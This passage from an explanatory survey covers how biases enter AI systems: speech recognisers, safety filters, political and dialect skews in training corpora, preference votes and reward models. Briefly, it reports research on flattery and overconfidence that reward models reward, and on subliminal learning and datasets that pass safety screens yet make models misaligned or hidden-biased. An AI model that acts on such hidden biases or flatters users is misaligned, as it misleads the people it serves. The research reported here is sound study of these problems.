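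They also warn against testing only for false flags. A filter that flags almost nothing in some language raises almost no false flags there, but it also misses most of the abuse, so it may look fairest in the language it handles worst. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells content-safety technology. Their proposed remedy, filters that recognise harmful behaviour instead of harmful words, is still untested. The measurements of existing filters use public test texts, so other researchers can check them.

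The 2026 results compare languages, while the best-known evidence about African American English concerns classifiers from 2019. Those classifiers flagged 46% of harmless text in that dialect, but the figure may not apply to today's filters, which would have to be tested. A company could test its own filter in an afternoon with a few thousand sentences. The result also matters for training, because developers use filters to screen training text and may remove harmless dialect from it.

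### How an error reaches the answer

When a voice assistant passes a bad transcript to its language model, the damage depends partly on whether the mistake is obvious. For example, for "please call Stella, ask her to bring these things", Meta's MMS produced a transcript that began "please costella escr to bring these things". A language model could detect the error and ask the user to repeat the request.

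Whisper's largest model made a more troublesome kind of error in the test by Ginjala and colleagues. A speaker with an Indian accent said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and the transcript read "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". The transcript has four substitutions and two insertions for seven spoken words, an error rate of 86%, but it is good English. Nothing in it would prompt the language model to ask for clarification, so the model would respond sensibly to the wrong sentence. Someone reading the conversation log would see a strange request followed by a reasonable reply, and would probably think the user had changed the subject.

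This type of error was concentrated among speakers with Indian accents, for whom inserted words amounted to 9.6% of the words spoken, compared with under 1% for Americans and Canadians. As a result, Whisper's largest model had a higher error rate for Indian accents than its smallest one (19.0% compared with 17.6%), even though it was much more accurate overall.

Getting even one or two words wrong can have serious consequences. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) tested four recognisers on conversations between nurses and patients at home, and all four were less accurate for Black patients. The test used recordings from only ten patients. The paper illustrates the errors with a sentence in which "cough" became "coffee" and "chest" became "just". If a language model summarised that visit, nothing in the transcript would show that the patient had mentioned a symptom.

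Errors from several components also add up. Suppose the recogniser mishears 20% of one group's requests and the input filter wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. Only 76% of that group's requests then reach the language model intact, compared with 94% for a group with rates of 5% and 1%. The language model may also treat the two groups' remaining requests differently, since it can react to dialect. A test of the final answers would show that the first group gets worse service, but not which component to fix.

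Testing components separately can miss a bias that appears only when they work together. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested three models that respond directly to speech. Transcription quality did not differ significantly between accents, yet women's voices with an Eastern European accent got low-quality advice 41.7% of the time, compared with 25.0% for women's voices with a southern British accent. The difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant, and the study used only a few voices. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026) found that the rate of poor or off-topic answers ranged from 15% to 33% across combinations of accent and gender, but these differences were not significant either. These results are a reason to test merged models as a whole with different voices, but they are not yet good evidence of a bias.

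### Finding a gap and removing it

Measuring these gaps takes little work compared with training a model. Koenecke and colleagues used about 20 hours of recordings that linguists had already transcribed for other research. A developer can run such a test on every candidate version before release. Outsiders can also test recognisers that companies rent out, but only after release. The filters inside a chatbot are usually harder for them to access.

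Some developers have run such tests. OpenAI evaluated Whisper on the collection of African American speech that Koenecke and colleagues had used. In the 2026 comparison, Whisper's largest model was the only one of the nine without a clear gap between Black and white speakers, with error rates of 10.3% and 9.4%, but its performance varied the most across accents. This may be because developers improve what they measure, but a single model can't establish that, and OpenAI's test collections also included some accented speech.

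*Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes an attempt to reduce a recogniser's higher error rate for African American English by training it further on recordings that a classifier had identified as that dialect. The relative disparity with mainstream speakers fell by 38.9%, but the error rate for the dialect fell by only 7.7% of its previous value. If the error rate for mainstream speakers stayed the same, these figures mean that the recogniser went from making about 25% more errors for African American English than for mainstream speakers to making about 15% more.

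Raising a safety filter's threshold for flagging text in a dialect means its speakers are wrongly flagged less often, but it also lets through more of the abuse directed at them. Sabadin and colleagues therefore argue that developers should measure both kinds of error whenever they change a filter. Reducing both requires better examples and labels, which take more work than changing the threshold.

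A company also has to be willing to pay for the improvement. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to American investors. In half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not disclose it in its next filing. The filings covered most system failures, which hurt the company directly, but only some cases of discrimination. Companies have to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, so an omission doesn't show that a company ignored a problem. The researchers argue that public authorities could turn harm to other people into a financial risk for companies by holding them accountable for it.

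## Studies of the training data

Part of the 2019 hate-speech classifiers' bias against African American English was already in the workers' labels, where somebody could have found it before training. Pre-training text and preference votes also exist before the model that learns from them, so a developer who spotted a bias there could fix the data before paying for the training run. Researchers have tried to find biases in dialogue transcripts, web pages and preference votes. This works best for patterns that are common in the data.

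### Dialogue data in 2017

Studies of the training data for conversational systems go back at least to *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2017), in which Henderson, Sinha and colleagues ran a classifier for hate speech and offensive language over four collections of conversations often used to train chatbots. The classifier marked as offensive 4.5% of the entries from political discussions on Reddit, 3.6% of those from Twitter, 2.3% of film dialogue and 0.1% of technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system.

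They then trained two dialogue models on the Twitter data and ran the same classifier on the models' answers. When the models chose words at random according to their probabilities, 4.1% of one model's answers and 3.6% of the other's were offensive, close to the rate in the tweets. When the same models, with unchanged weights, searched for the most probable answer instead, both rates fell below 0.5%. The data predicted fairly well what the models had learned, but how often users would see offensive answers depended on a setting that developers choose after training.

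The classifier made mistakes, such as labeling the computing phrase "killing a process" as hate speech. Henderson and colleagues corrected that one by hand. Any mistakes they missed would affect the counts for both the tweets and the answers, so the two rates could agree partly because the classifier mislabeled both in the same way.

In a second experiment, the researchers tried to remove gender bias by correcting the word vectors a model starts from. Word vectors are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Language models of that period often started from ready-made vectors, which associate many professions with one gender. The researchers trained one model with ordinary vectors and another with vectors corrected for gender. After a stereotypically male profession, 75.5% of the gendered words in the first model's text were male, compared with 74.4% in the second's. The correction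 presumably had so little effect because both models then learned from the same billion words of text, which also contained the associations.

### Political documents in open corpora

The Allen Institute for AI's open data made a much larger study possible. *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues, 2025) first examined the data used to train the institute's Olmo 2 model. A 2026 revision covers Olmo 3 and adds two models trained on other text collections, Falcon (RefinedWeb) and Pythia (the Pile).

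Olmo 2's main pre-training corpus takes up 22.4 terabytes, so the researchers drew a random sample of 299,915 documents. They used reservoir sampling, which needs only one pass through the data. To draw $N$ documents, the program keeps the first $N$ it reads. It then accepts each later document with probability $N/i$, where $i$ is the document's position in the corpus, and each accepted document replaces a randomly chosen document in the sample. Every document ends up with the same chance of being in the sample.

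A sample of this size leaves little room for chance. About 4.3% of the documents leaned left, with a margin of error of only 0.07 percentage points. The larger uncertainty comes from the classifier that decided what leaned left. For the revision, the researchers used the language models Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, and checked them against 2,923 news articles that people had labelled. Qwen's results were typical:

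| Human label | Share that Qwen found | Share of Qwen's labels that were right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Left | 51% | 86% |
| Neutral | 90% | 61% |
| Right | 73% | 81% |

Qwen missed about half of the left-leaning articles, usually by labeling them neutral, but only about a quarter of the right-leaning ones, so the leftward skew looks smaller than it is. If a corpus had 1,000 left-leaning and 500 right-leaning articles, Qwen would find about 506 and 364 of them, and the ratio would appear to be 1.4 instead of 2.

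Non-political pages mislabeled as political could distort the ratio in either direction. The classifier gave a political label to only about 5.4% of documents in the pre-training corpora. If it mislabeled just 1% of non-political pages this way, those pages would make up more than a sixth of the documents labeled political. The check on news articles cannot rule this out, because most web pages are not news.

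Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. For each right-leaning document, there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning ones in the pre-training corpora, 4.47 in Olmo 3's preference data, and 6.29 in the examples used for its first stage of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data contained less political text than the pre-training corpora.

Ceron and colleagues also ran a check that did not rely on the classifier's label for each article. They counted pages from news outlets with a known slant. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.34% of RefinedWeb, about six times the 0.22% from right-leaning ones. But their list contained 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones, so the average left-leaning outlet supplied only about 1.6 times as much as the average right-leaning one. The check supports the direction of the skew but is little help in estimating its size.

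### What a correlation over eight issues can show

Ceron and colleagues compared the positions found in the data with those of the models on eight policy issues, such as environmental protection, migration, and law and order. For each dataset, they measured how far documents supporting a policy outnumbered those opposing it. They tested the models with statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. Each dataset and each model received a score for each issue, and the researchers calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores.

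The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. The seven comparisons behind that average look like this:

| Model | Data | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Olmo 3, base | Main pre-training corpus | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, base | Later, more selective corpus | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3, after fine-tuning on examples | Those examples | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
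| Olmo 3, after preference training | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, finished assistant | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

Five of the seven comparisons involve versions of one model, so the table covers only three model families. One of those, Pythia, often gave invalid answers, and its correlation could be due to chance. The intervals are wide because each correlation is calculated from only eight points.

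A harder problem is that the pre-training corpora resemble each other so closely. Their own positions on the eight issues correlate at 0.96 on average. If RefinedWeb and Olmo 3's corpus match that well, Falcon's correlation of 0.88 with RefinedWeb mathematically guarantees a correlation of at least 0.71 with Olmo 3's corpus, which Falcon never saw in that form:

$$0.88 \times 0.96 - \sqrt{(1-0.88^2)(1-0.96^2)} \approx 0.71$$

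The match therefore cannot show that Falcon took its positions from RefinedWeb in particular. It also cannot show how strongly a model will hold a position, because the correlation would be 1 whether the model's scores were all exactly twice those of its data or all exactly half.

Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association. They did not train a second model on altered data to see whether its answers changed too. In some earlier experiments that they cite, further training on chosen political texts shifted the models' leaning only slightly. The leaning plausibly comes mostly from pre-training, since Olmo 3's base model already leans the same way as the finished assistant on each issue. But the fine-tuning data also lean that way, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of pre-training and fine-tuning.

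Even so, a developer could have used these counts before training to predict correctly that the assistant would favour environmental protection and oppose strict migration policy. The similarity of the corpora also helps explain why competing chatbots, including one marketed as conservative, gave left-leaning answers in the *Washington Post*'s test. Developers would still need to test the models to find out how often they give such answers, or how a 30-word limit would change an answer.

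### Patterns in preference votes

Ceron and colleagues decided in advance to look for political slant. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, wanted to find patterns that nobody had thought of, and they looked for them in preference data. Their method works on the pairs of answers in four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one list from the other leaves a description of how the two answers differ.
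2. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from a small set of recurring features. The researchers allowed 32 features per dataset, with an average of four active in any pair. This limit pushes each feature towards a single recognisable contrast, such as one answer using emojis and the other not.
3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes the contrast in words. A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers discard the feature if the smaller model's judgements do not match its values.
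4. A regression estimates how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of winning.

The regression is a close relative of the formula for the invented "notably" example. If $z$ is the strength of a feature in answer A relative to answer B, and $\ell$ is the difference in their lengths, the probability that people prefer A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)}}$$

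A positive $\beta$ means that answers with the feature win more often than other answers of the same length. Without the length term, many features would look popular only because they make an answer longer.

The researchers analysed seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 mixture and a collection of Reddit votes. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. Some of the results:

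| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---:|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
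| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |

LMArena is a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. A change of −31 points means a refusal would win only about 35 of 100 contests against an otherwise similar answer that complied. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which this feature was strongest, they found that most of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, while the winning answer was often unsafe. The HH-RLHF raters had the opposite preference. Developers often combine several such datasets, so an assistant may be trained on contradictory examples of when to refuse.

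The sustainability result shows why someone has to read the examples. Three quarters of the voters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the result. Apparently the answers brought up sustainability when it was irrelevant to the question. A reward model trained on the votes could still learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, including in answers to questions about recycling.

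Unlike the political study, the study of LMArena votes included an experiment. The researchers trained a small reward model on the votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, where the model has to give the best of several answers the highest score. On safety questions, it succeeded 8.9% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing. They then reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained the model again. Its score on safety questions rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on the other parts of the test.

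The gain shows that the method found votes that caused the problem. The result is smaller than "37% safer" might suggest, because the corrected reward model still failed more than half of the safety questions and the researchers did not train an assistant with it. Reversing a vote also teaches the reward model the opposite preference, whereas deleting it would only remove a bad example.

LMArena also uses these votes to produce a widely used ranking, so they affect how people judge finished models. After a similar correction, the ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. OpenAI's A/B test for GPT-4o was similarly circular because it relied on user votes.

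On average, the 32 features captured about two thirds of what a reward model could learn about people's choices beyond guessing, so the rest could contain a bias. The method is especially likely to miss rare habits. Each feature in the researchers' published selection appeared in at least 3% of pairs, whereas OpenAI found mentions of goblins in its fine-tuning data by searching for words it already suspected.

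The first three steps of the analysis don't need any votes. They show how the answers in a dataset differ, and raters can express a preference only about differences that exist. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, the votes will contain no information about formality. A developer can check which differences are present before paying raters, and generate more varied answers if an important one is missing.

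### Dialect lost before training

Bias can also come from missing text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open pre-training corpora for African American English. The share of documents that a classifier labeled as African American English was 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is relatively lightly filtered, and 0.007% in the original RedPajama. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text, it was 0.0009%, or about one in 110,000.

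These shares can't fairly be compared with the Black share of the US population, roughly one in seven, because not all Black Americans speak the dialect and many who do would write a web page in standard English. The shares are also uncertain. The classifier was trained on tweets, and three native speakers checked a sample of the texts it had picked out of C4, a widely used web corpus. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 50 to 60%, and in only 23.0% of those to which it gave 90% or more. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of rappers. The true share may therefore be even lower, unless the classifier also missed many examples of the dialect.

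C4's filter removed every page that contained a word from a block list, and a version without this step also exists. The classifier found 447,032 documents in African American English in the unfiltered version and 280,604 in the filtered one. The block list thus removed 37% of these documents, compared with about 8% of all documents. The most common grammatical feature before filtering was the omission of "is", as in "he running", but it was much less prominent afterwards.

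Newer filters use models to judge the quality of a page. *AboutMe* (2024), which examined ten filters for quality and English, describes two common types of filter. One scores a page by its similarity to text the developer considers good, such as Wikipedia. The other applies simple rules about length, repetition and the frequency of symbols and common words. Deas and colleagues tested 16 model-based filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 of them were more likely to remove text in African American English than text in the English typical of white Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good writing. Few people would have guessed this, so a developer has to measure what a filter removes.

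That count of 13 is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers chose the test documents with the same classifier, taking only those it gave at least an 80% probability of being in the dialect. In C4, the native speakers had found the dialect in only about 30% of such documents. The supposed dialect texts were also about a third shorter on average than the others. Some filters may have been correctly rejecting lists of search terms. Repeating the test with documents that native speakers had confirmed as dialect would settle this.

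The text left after filtering may represent the dialect poorly. About 12% of the dialect documents in filtered C4 overlapped with hip hop lyrics. The native speakers thought that 51% of the texts in which they found features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to have been written by a human, and others were companies' social media posts imitating the dialect. The speakers also rated 24.5% of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, but this figure is unreliable because they agreed with each other on it no more often than would be expected by chance.

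If the models' training data contained the dialect mostly in lyrics and imitations, that could explain Hofmann and colleagues' finding that language models rate its speakers negatively. But Deas and colleagues measured only text and did not train a model to test this. Both versions of C4 are public, so someone could test whether the missing documents make a difference by training the same small model on each version and comparing how the two respond to the dialect.

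### How much of a corpus anyone can read

Outsiders can do such studies only with open data. Deas and colleagues could not examine the corpora behind GPT-4o or Llama 3, and *AboutMe* notes that companies sometimes describe their data selection too vaguely for others to reproduce it. Corpora that imitate the commercial ones offer some guidance. The political study suggests that they may be enough to detect a broad pattern that most web text shares, but they would not reveal a skew in one company's private fine-tuning data.

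The developer has no such obstacle, but it still has to deal with the volume of data. The political classifier needed about a day on one processor to label 100,000 documents. At that speed, one processor would take 85 years to label the 3.1 billion documents in Olmo 2's main corpus. A company with 1,000 processors could finish in about a month, but each new question would take another month unless the company asked all its questions in the same pass.

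Sampling takes much less work and is effective for common patterns. For rare ones, it has the same limits as testing random conversations. By the rule of three, finding no sign of a problem in a sample of 300,000 documents is compatible with the problem appearing in as many as one document in 100,000. That would be 31,000 documents in Olmo 2's corpus. Searching the whole corpus for a particular word finds much rarer cases, but someone has to suspect that word first.

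### Bias in data that looks harmless

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a bias from text that contains no trace of it, in which case even reading every document would not be enough to find it. They named this subliminal learning. In one example, they instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed anything that was not a number, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the sequences. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

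The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. The instruction to love cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher generates. Training the student to reproduce those numbers can also shift it towards the teacher's preference for cats. A company that trains its model on a different company's outputs usually starts from different weights, so it has less reason to worry about this than about its model copying visible habits.

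The effect also seems fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. One student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals and similar questions, compared with 8.9% before training. When the researchers removed the standing instruction that had accompanied the training examples, the rate fell to 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA. However, Cloud and colleagues had also found it in OpenAI's models through the company's fine-tuning service, whose method is private. The LoRA results therefore make the effect look less likely in a full training run, but they do not rule it out for every commercial model.

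Two other recent papers concern data that people could read but would probably accept. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a dataset with little effect by itself can give a model a hidden bias once developers combine it with clean data. Both teams set out to produce these effects, so their results do not indicate how often ordinary data would cause them by accident. The results do mean that approving each dataset separately cannot guarantee a model free of these problems.

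It may help to examine the data together with the base model that will learn from them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, studied models that behave badly in many situations after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples. They used the base model's internal representations to measure how close test questions were to the average training example. The closer a question was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and bad behaviour averaged −0.73. A developer can calculate these distances before fine-tuning and use them to choose which questions to test afterwards. But all of these datasets were harmful to begin with, so the result helps predict where a known problem will spread and does not show that the measurement would expose a harmful dataset that looks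 harmless.

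## Examinations of reward models

Developers release an assistant without its reward model, so users never see the reward model, but training on its scores makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common throughout the assistant's output. Months after release, OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a score of this kind. Developers build a reward model before they use it to train the assistant, so they could look for such a bias before it affects the assistant.

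A reward model is easier to test than a chatbot. A tester may need thousands of samples before a chatbot gives a rare answer, but a reward model will score any text she supplies, including answers that no assistant would ever give. Scoring the same text again normally gives the same result, so a single pair of answers can reveal a difference in score. She still needs many pairs to show that the difference holds generally.

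### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, took this idea as far as it would go. Their method, exhaustive token search, scores every possible one-token answer to a question:

1. Choose a question that calls for a value judgement and a short answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
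2. Attach each token in the model's vocabulary as the answer. Models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000 tokens and those built on Meta's Llama 3 about 128,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code.
3. Record the score of each answer.
4. Sort the list and read the top and the bottom.

The method needs only scores, so it is black-box testing of a single component. The researchers applied it to ten open reward models. Two came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE" and the one built on Llama to "freedom".

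The lowest scores were more worrying. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence, but "blacks" ranked close to them. The Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to code fragments, but "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in its vocabulary.

The researchers compared the scores with human judgements from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things and choose the one they rank higher. The site had collected 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users, covering about 7,500 items. All ten reward models scored the same items as answers to a similar question.

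| Item | Rank among visitors | Average rank among the ten models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

Christian and colleagues suggest that identity terms appear unusually often in the unsafe answers that raters reject, and that reward models therefore learn to give the terms themselves low scores. Safety filters that flag harmless sentences containing the word "gay" have the same fault. The researchers did not check this explanation against the models' training data.

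The researchers had software swap tokens in and out of longer answers to push one reward model's score as low as possible. "Jews" turned up in the lowest-scoring answers to questions about both "the greatest thing ever" and "the worst thing ever". If the model had learned contempt, the word should have scored well as an answer to the second question. Low scores on both give some support to the idea that the model learned to avoid the topic, though the answers also contained code fragments, which score badly anyway. Avoidance could still do harm, since an answer that mentions a group might lose to one that leaves it out.

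The human ranking is a rough benchmark, because the website's visitors are not a representative sample and they also saw pictures. It would also be strange for an assistant to call "Black people" the greatest thing ever, however it was trained. Comparing the scores for the names of many groups, including majorities, would show whether the low scores are specific to minorities.

Another finding suggests that reward models inherit some biases from their base models. For the question about "the best thing ever", all ten models gave higher scores to more common words, partly because positive words are common. After the researchers allowed for this, the effect remained in only two models for that question, but in eight for "the worst thing ever". Preference data should teach a reward model little about how common a word is, whereas a base model does learn this.

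### "Freedom" and "love"

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further on preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), most of the same researchers therefore asked whether the reward model inherits values from that language model. They tested ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They expanded the earlier study's three questions to 54, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

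They scored words from two lists that psychologists compiled. "Agency" words concern individual goals, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". "Communion" words concern relationships, such as "love", "family" and "friendship". For questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed. If the models had simply given some words higher scores whatever the question, the differences would not have reversed.

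The two families' average results were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart, an effect size that psychologists call medium. If the results follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen result from one family would exceed one from the other about 61 or 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the families were alike.

The Llama-based models lean towards freedom only in comparison with the Gemma-based models. On average, their ten highest-scoring tokens included 3.67 communion words, such as "love", and 2.33 agency words, such as "freedom". The Gemma-based models' top ten included five communion words and no agency words.

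A second word list, covering five moral themes, gave less clear results. For words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the families differed in the same direction whether the question was about the best thing or the worst. That looks more like a difference in how the models score certain words than a difference in values. The direction clearly reversed only for words about care.

Christian and colleagues then tested the language models from which the reward models were built. They calculated how likely small Gemma and Llama models were to answer with each of 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists. The same split appeared in the versions trained as assistants and in the base models, which had not been trained on the reward models' preference data. A search of the preference votes, like the one by Movva and colleagues, could not have found this bias. Two reward models can learn from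 identical votes and still differ, so a developer also has to test the reward model itself.

### Treating the difference between two models as a reward

The researchers also compared language models using a formula from preference training. In the "notably" example, training multiplied the odds of an answer with a bonus $b$ by $e^{b/\beta}$. The general version is

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_1(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

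Here $x$ is the question and $y$ a possible answer. $\pi_1(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives this answer before training, and $\pi_2(y \mid x)$ is the probability afterwards. The reward for the answer is $r(x,y)$, and $\beta$ sets the drift penalty, as before. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

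The last term, $c(x)$, is the same for every answer to a given question, so it does not affect their ranking. The formula gives an implicit reward, the reward that would have turned the first model into the second. It works for almost any two models, even if neither was trained from the other. If the second model is ten times as likely as the first to answer "freedom" and $\beta$ is 0.1, then "freedom" has an implicit reward of about 0.23, plus the constant.

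Used directly, the formula picks out junk. Suppose a code fragment has a probability of $10^{-12}$ in one model and $10^{-8}$ in the other. The logarithm of the ratio is 9.2, compared with 2.3 for a word whose probability rises from 5% to 50%, although neither model would ever produce the fragment. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, $p$ in the first model and $q$ in the second:

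$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

The word now scores about 0.63, and the fragment scores less than one ten-millionth. As a check, the researchers trained a Gemma model to answer with ten words about authority, and all ten ranked at the top by weighted score.

They then applied the weighted score to Gemma and Llama assistants, using the question about the greatest thing ever. In the comparison from a small Gemma to a small Llama, "Freedom" scored highest among the 85,517 tokens the models share, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

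This test requires access to the probabilities of particular words. It could also help with assistants trained by direct preference optimisation, which have no separate reward model, because a tester could compare the language model before and after that stage of training. However, she could do this only once the assistant had been trained, so she could not check the reward beforehand.

### How much preference data removes an inherited bias

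Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models to see whether more preference data would remove the difference. They started from a small Llama and a small Gemma and kept everything else the same. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap in how the two models ranked agency and communion words was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. The Gemma-based model had learned to score words such as "choice" higher, and the Llama-based model had learned to score words such as "families" higher.

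A second set of runs used different amounts of data, from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. The gap shrank as the data grew, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of it. That figure is tentative because it comes from one pair of models at each amount of data, two kinds of value and one question.

A reward model built on Qwen, a third family of models, from Alibaba, favoured communion words even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the Llama-based model remained even with the largest amount of data. Two reward models from another developer, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, still had a striking gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That developer's method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, so it may have preserved the bias too.

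A developer can't assume that a large preference dataset will overwrite whatever the base model learned. Before choosing a base model, the developer could run the same word lists on reward models built from two or three candidates, which would take little work.

### Lower accuracy on African American English

A reward model can also be less accurate for some users than for others. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested this for African American English. They translated 1,843 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, into the dialect, using software that applied grammar and spelling rules checked by speakers of the dialect. They then counted how often each of 17 reward models gave the better answer the higher score.

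All 17 reward models were less accurate on the translated texts, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74%, so the models made nearly a fifth more mistakes. In one case, the reward model correctly scored a refusal higher when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher when the question was translated to "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

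This test is harsher than ordinary training because the researchers translated both the questions and the candidate answers. In training, an assistant mostly writes standard English even when the user does not, so translating only the questions would come closer to the inputs the reward model will receive.

The researchers also compared each answer's score in mainstream English with its score in the dialect. Every reward model gave the mainstream versions higher scores on average, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. The results were mixed for 2,365 texts that people had written in the dialect, mostly tweets, and their human translations into mainstream English. Six models gave the mainstream versions higher scores, nine gave the dialect versions higher scores, and two showed no clear difference. Speakers of the dialect had rated text from part of the translation software as only moderately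 natural, so awkward writing may explain some of the dialect answers' lower scores. The human-written texts had a different flaw, since they were not answers to any question.

Mire and colleagues also found that the models steer conversations towards mainstream English. Even when the question was in African American English, all 17 gave higher scores to a mainstream answer. The effect was only a little smaller than for mainstream questions, so it may largely reflect a general preference for mainstream answers, which could include a reaction to awkward translations. It is also uncertain whether the steering harms users. Mire and colleagues cite work by Finch and colleagues in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable than one that used standard English. The drop in accuracy is easier to judge, because nobody benefits when a reward model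 picks the worse answer more often.

### Length, confidence and flattery in newer models

Developers have known about some reward model biases for years and have tried to remove them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether these efforts had succeeded. They examined an older reward model, DeBERTa, and four recent ones, including the top model in a public ranking.

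The test for length bias used school mathematics problems, where an answer can be longer without being less correct. Each problem had two correct answers, one of about 171 words and one of about 477, and a wrong answer of about 184 words. DeBERTa scored the correct answer above the wrong one much more often when the correct answer was long. Several newer models did so less often when it was long, sometimes scoring a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the old preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

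To test how expressed confidence affects scores, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began this way. All five models also gave wrong answers higher scores without a hedge than with one. An assistant trained on such scores would learn to sound certain when it is wrong.

The test for flattery included a suggested answer in the user's message and used only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. The highest rates were 63% for DeBERTa and 58% for a recent model from the Allen Institute for AI.

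They also found two less familiar biases. The order of the options in a multiple-choice question affected the scores of all five models. Scores also depended slightly on how closely an answer resembled the style of particular language models. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some combinations. A reward model could therefore favour an assistant for sounding like a particular language model.

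The researchers then tried to remove the biases by altering the reward models' activations. To correct for length, they averaged the activations for long correct answers and for short correct ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $p$, scaled to length 1. For each new answer, they then remove the part of its activations $h$ that points in that direction:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

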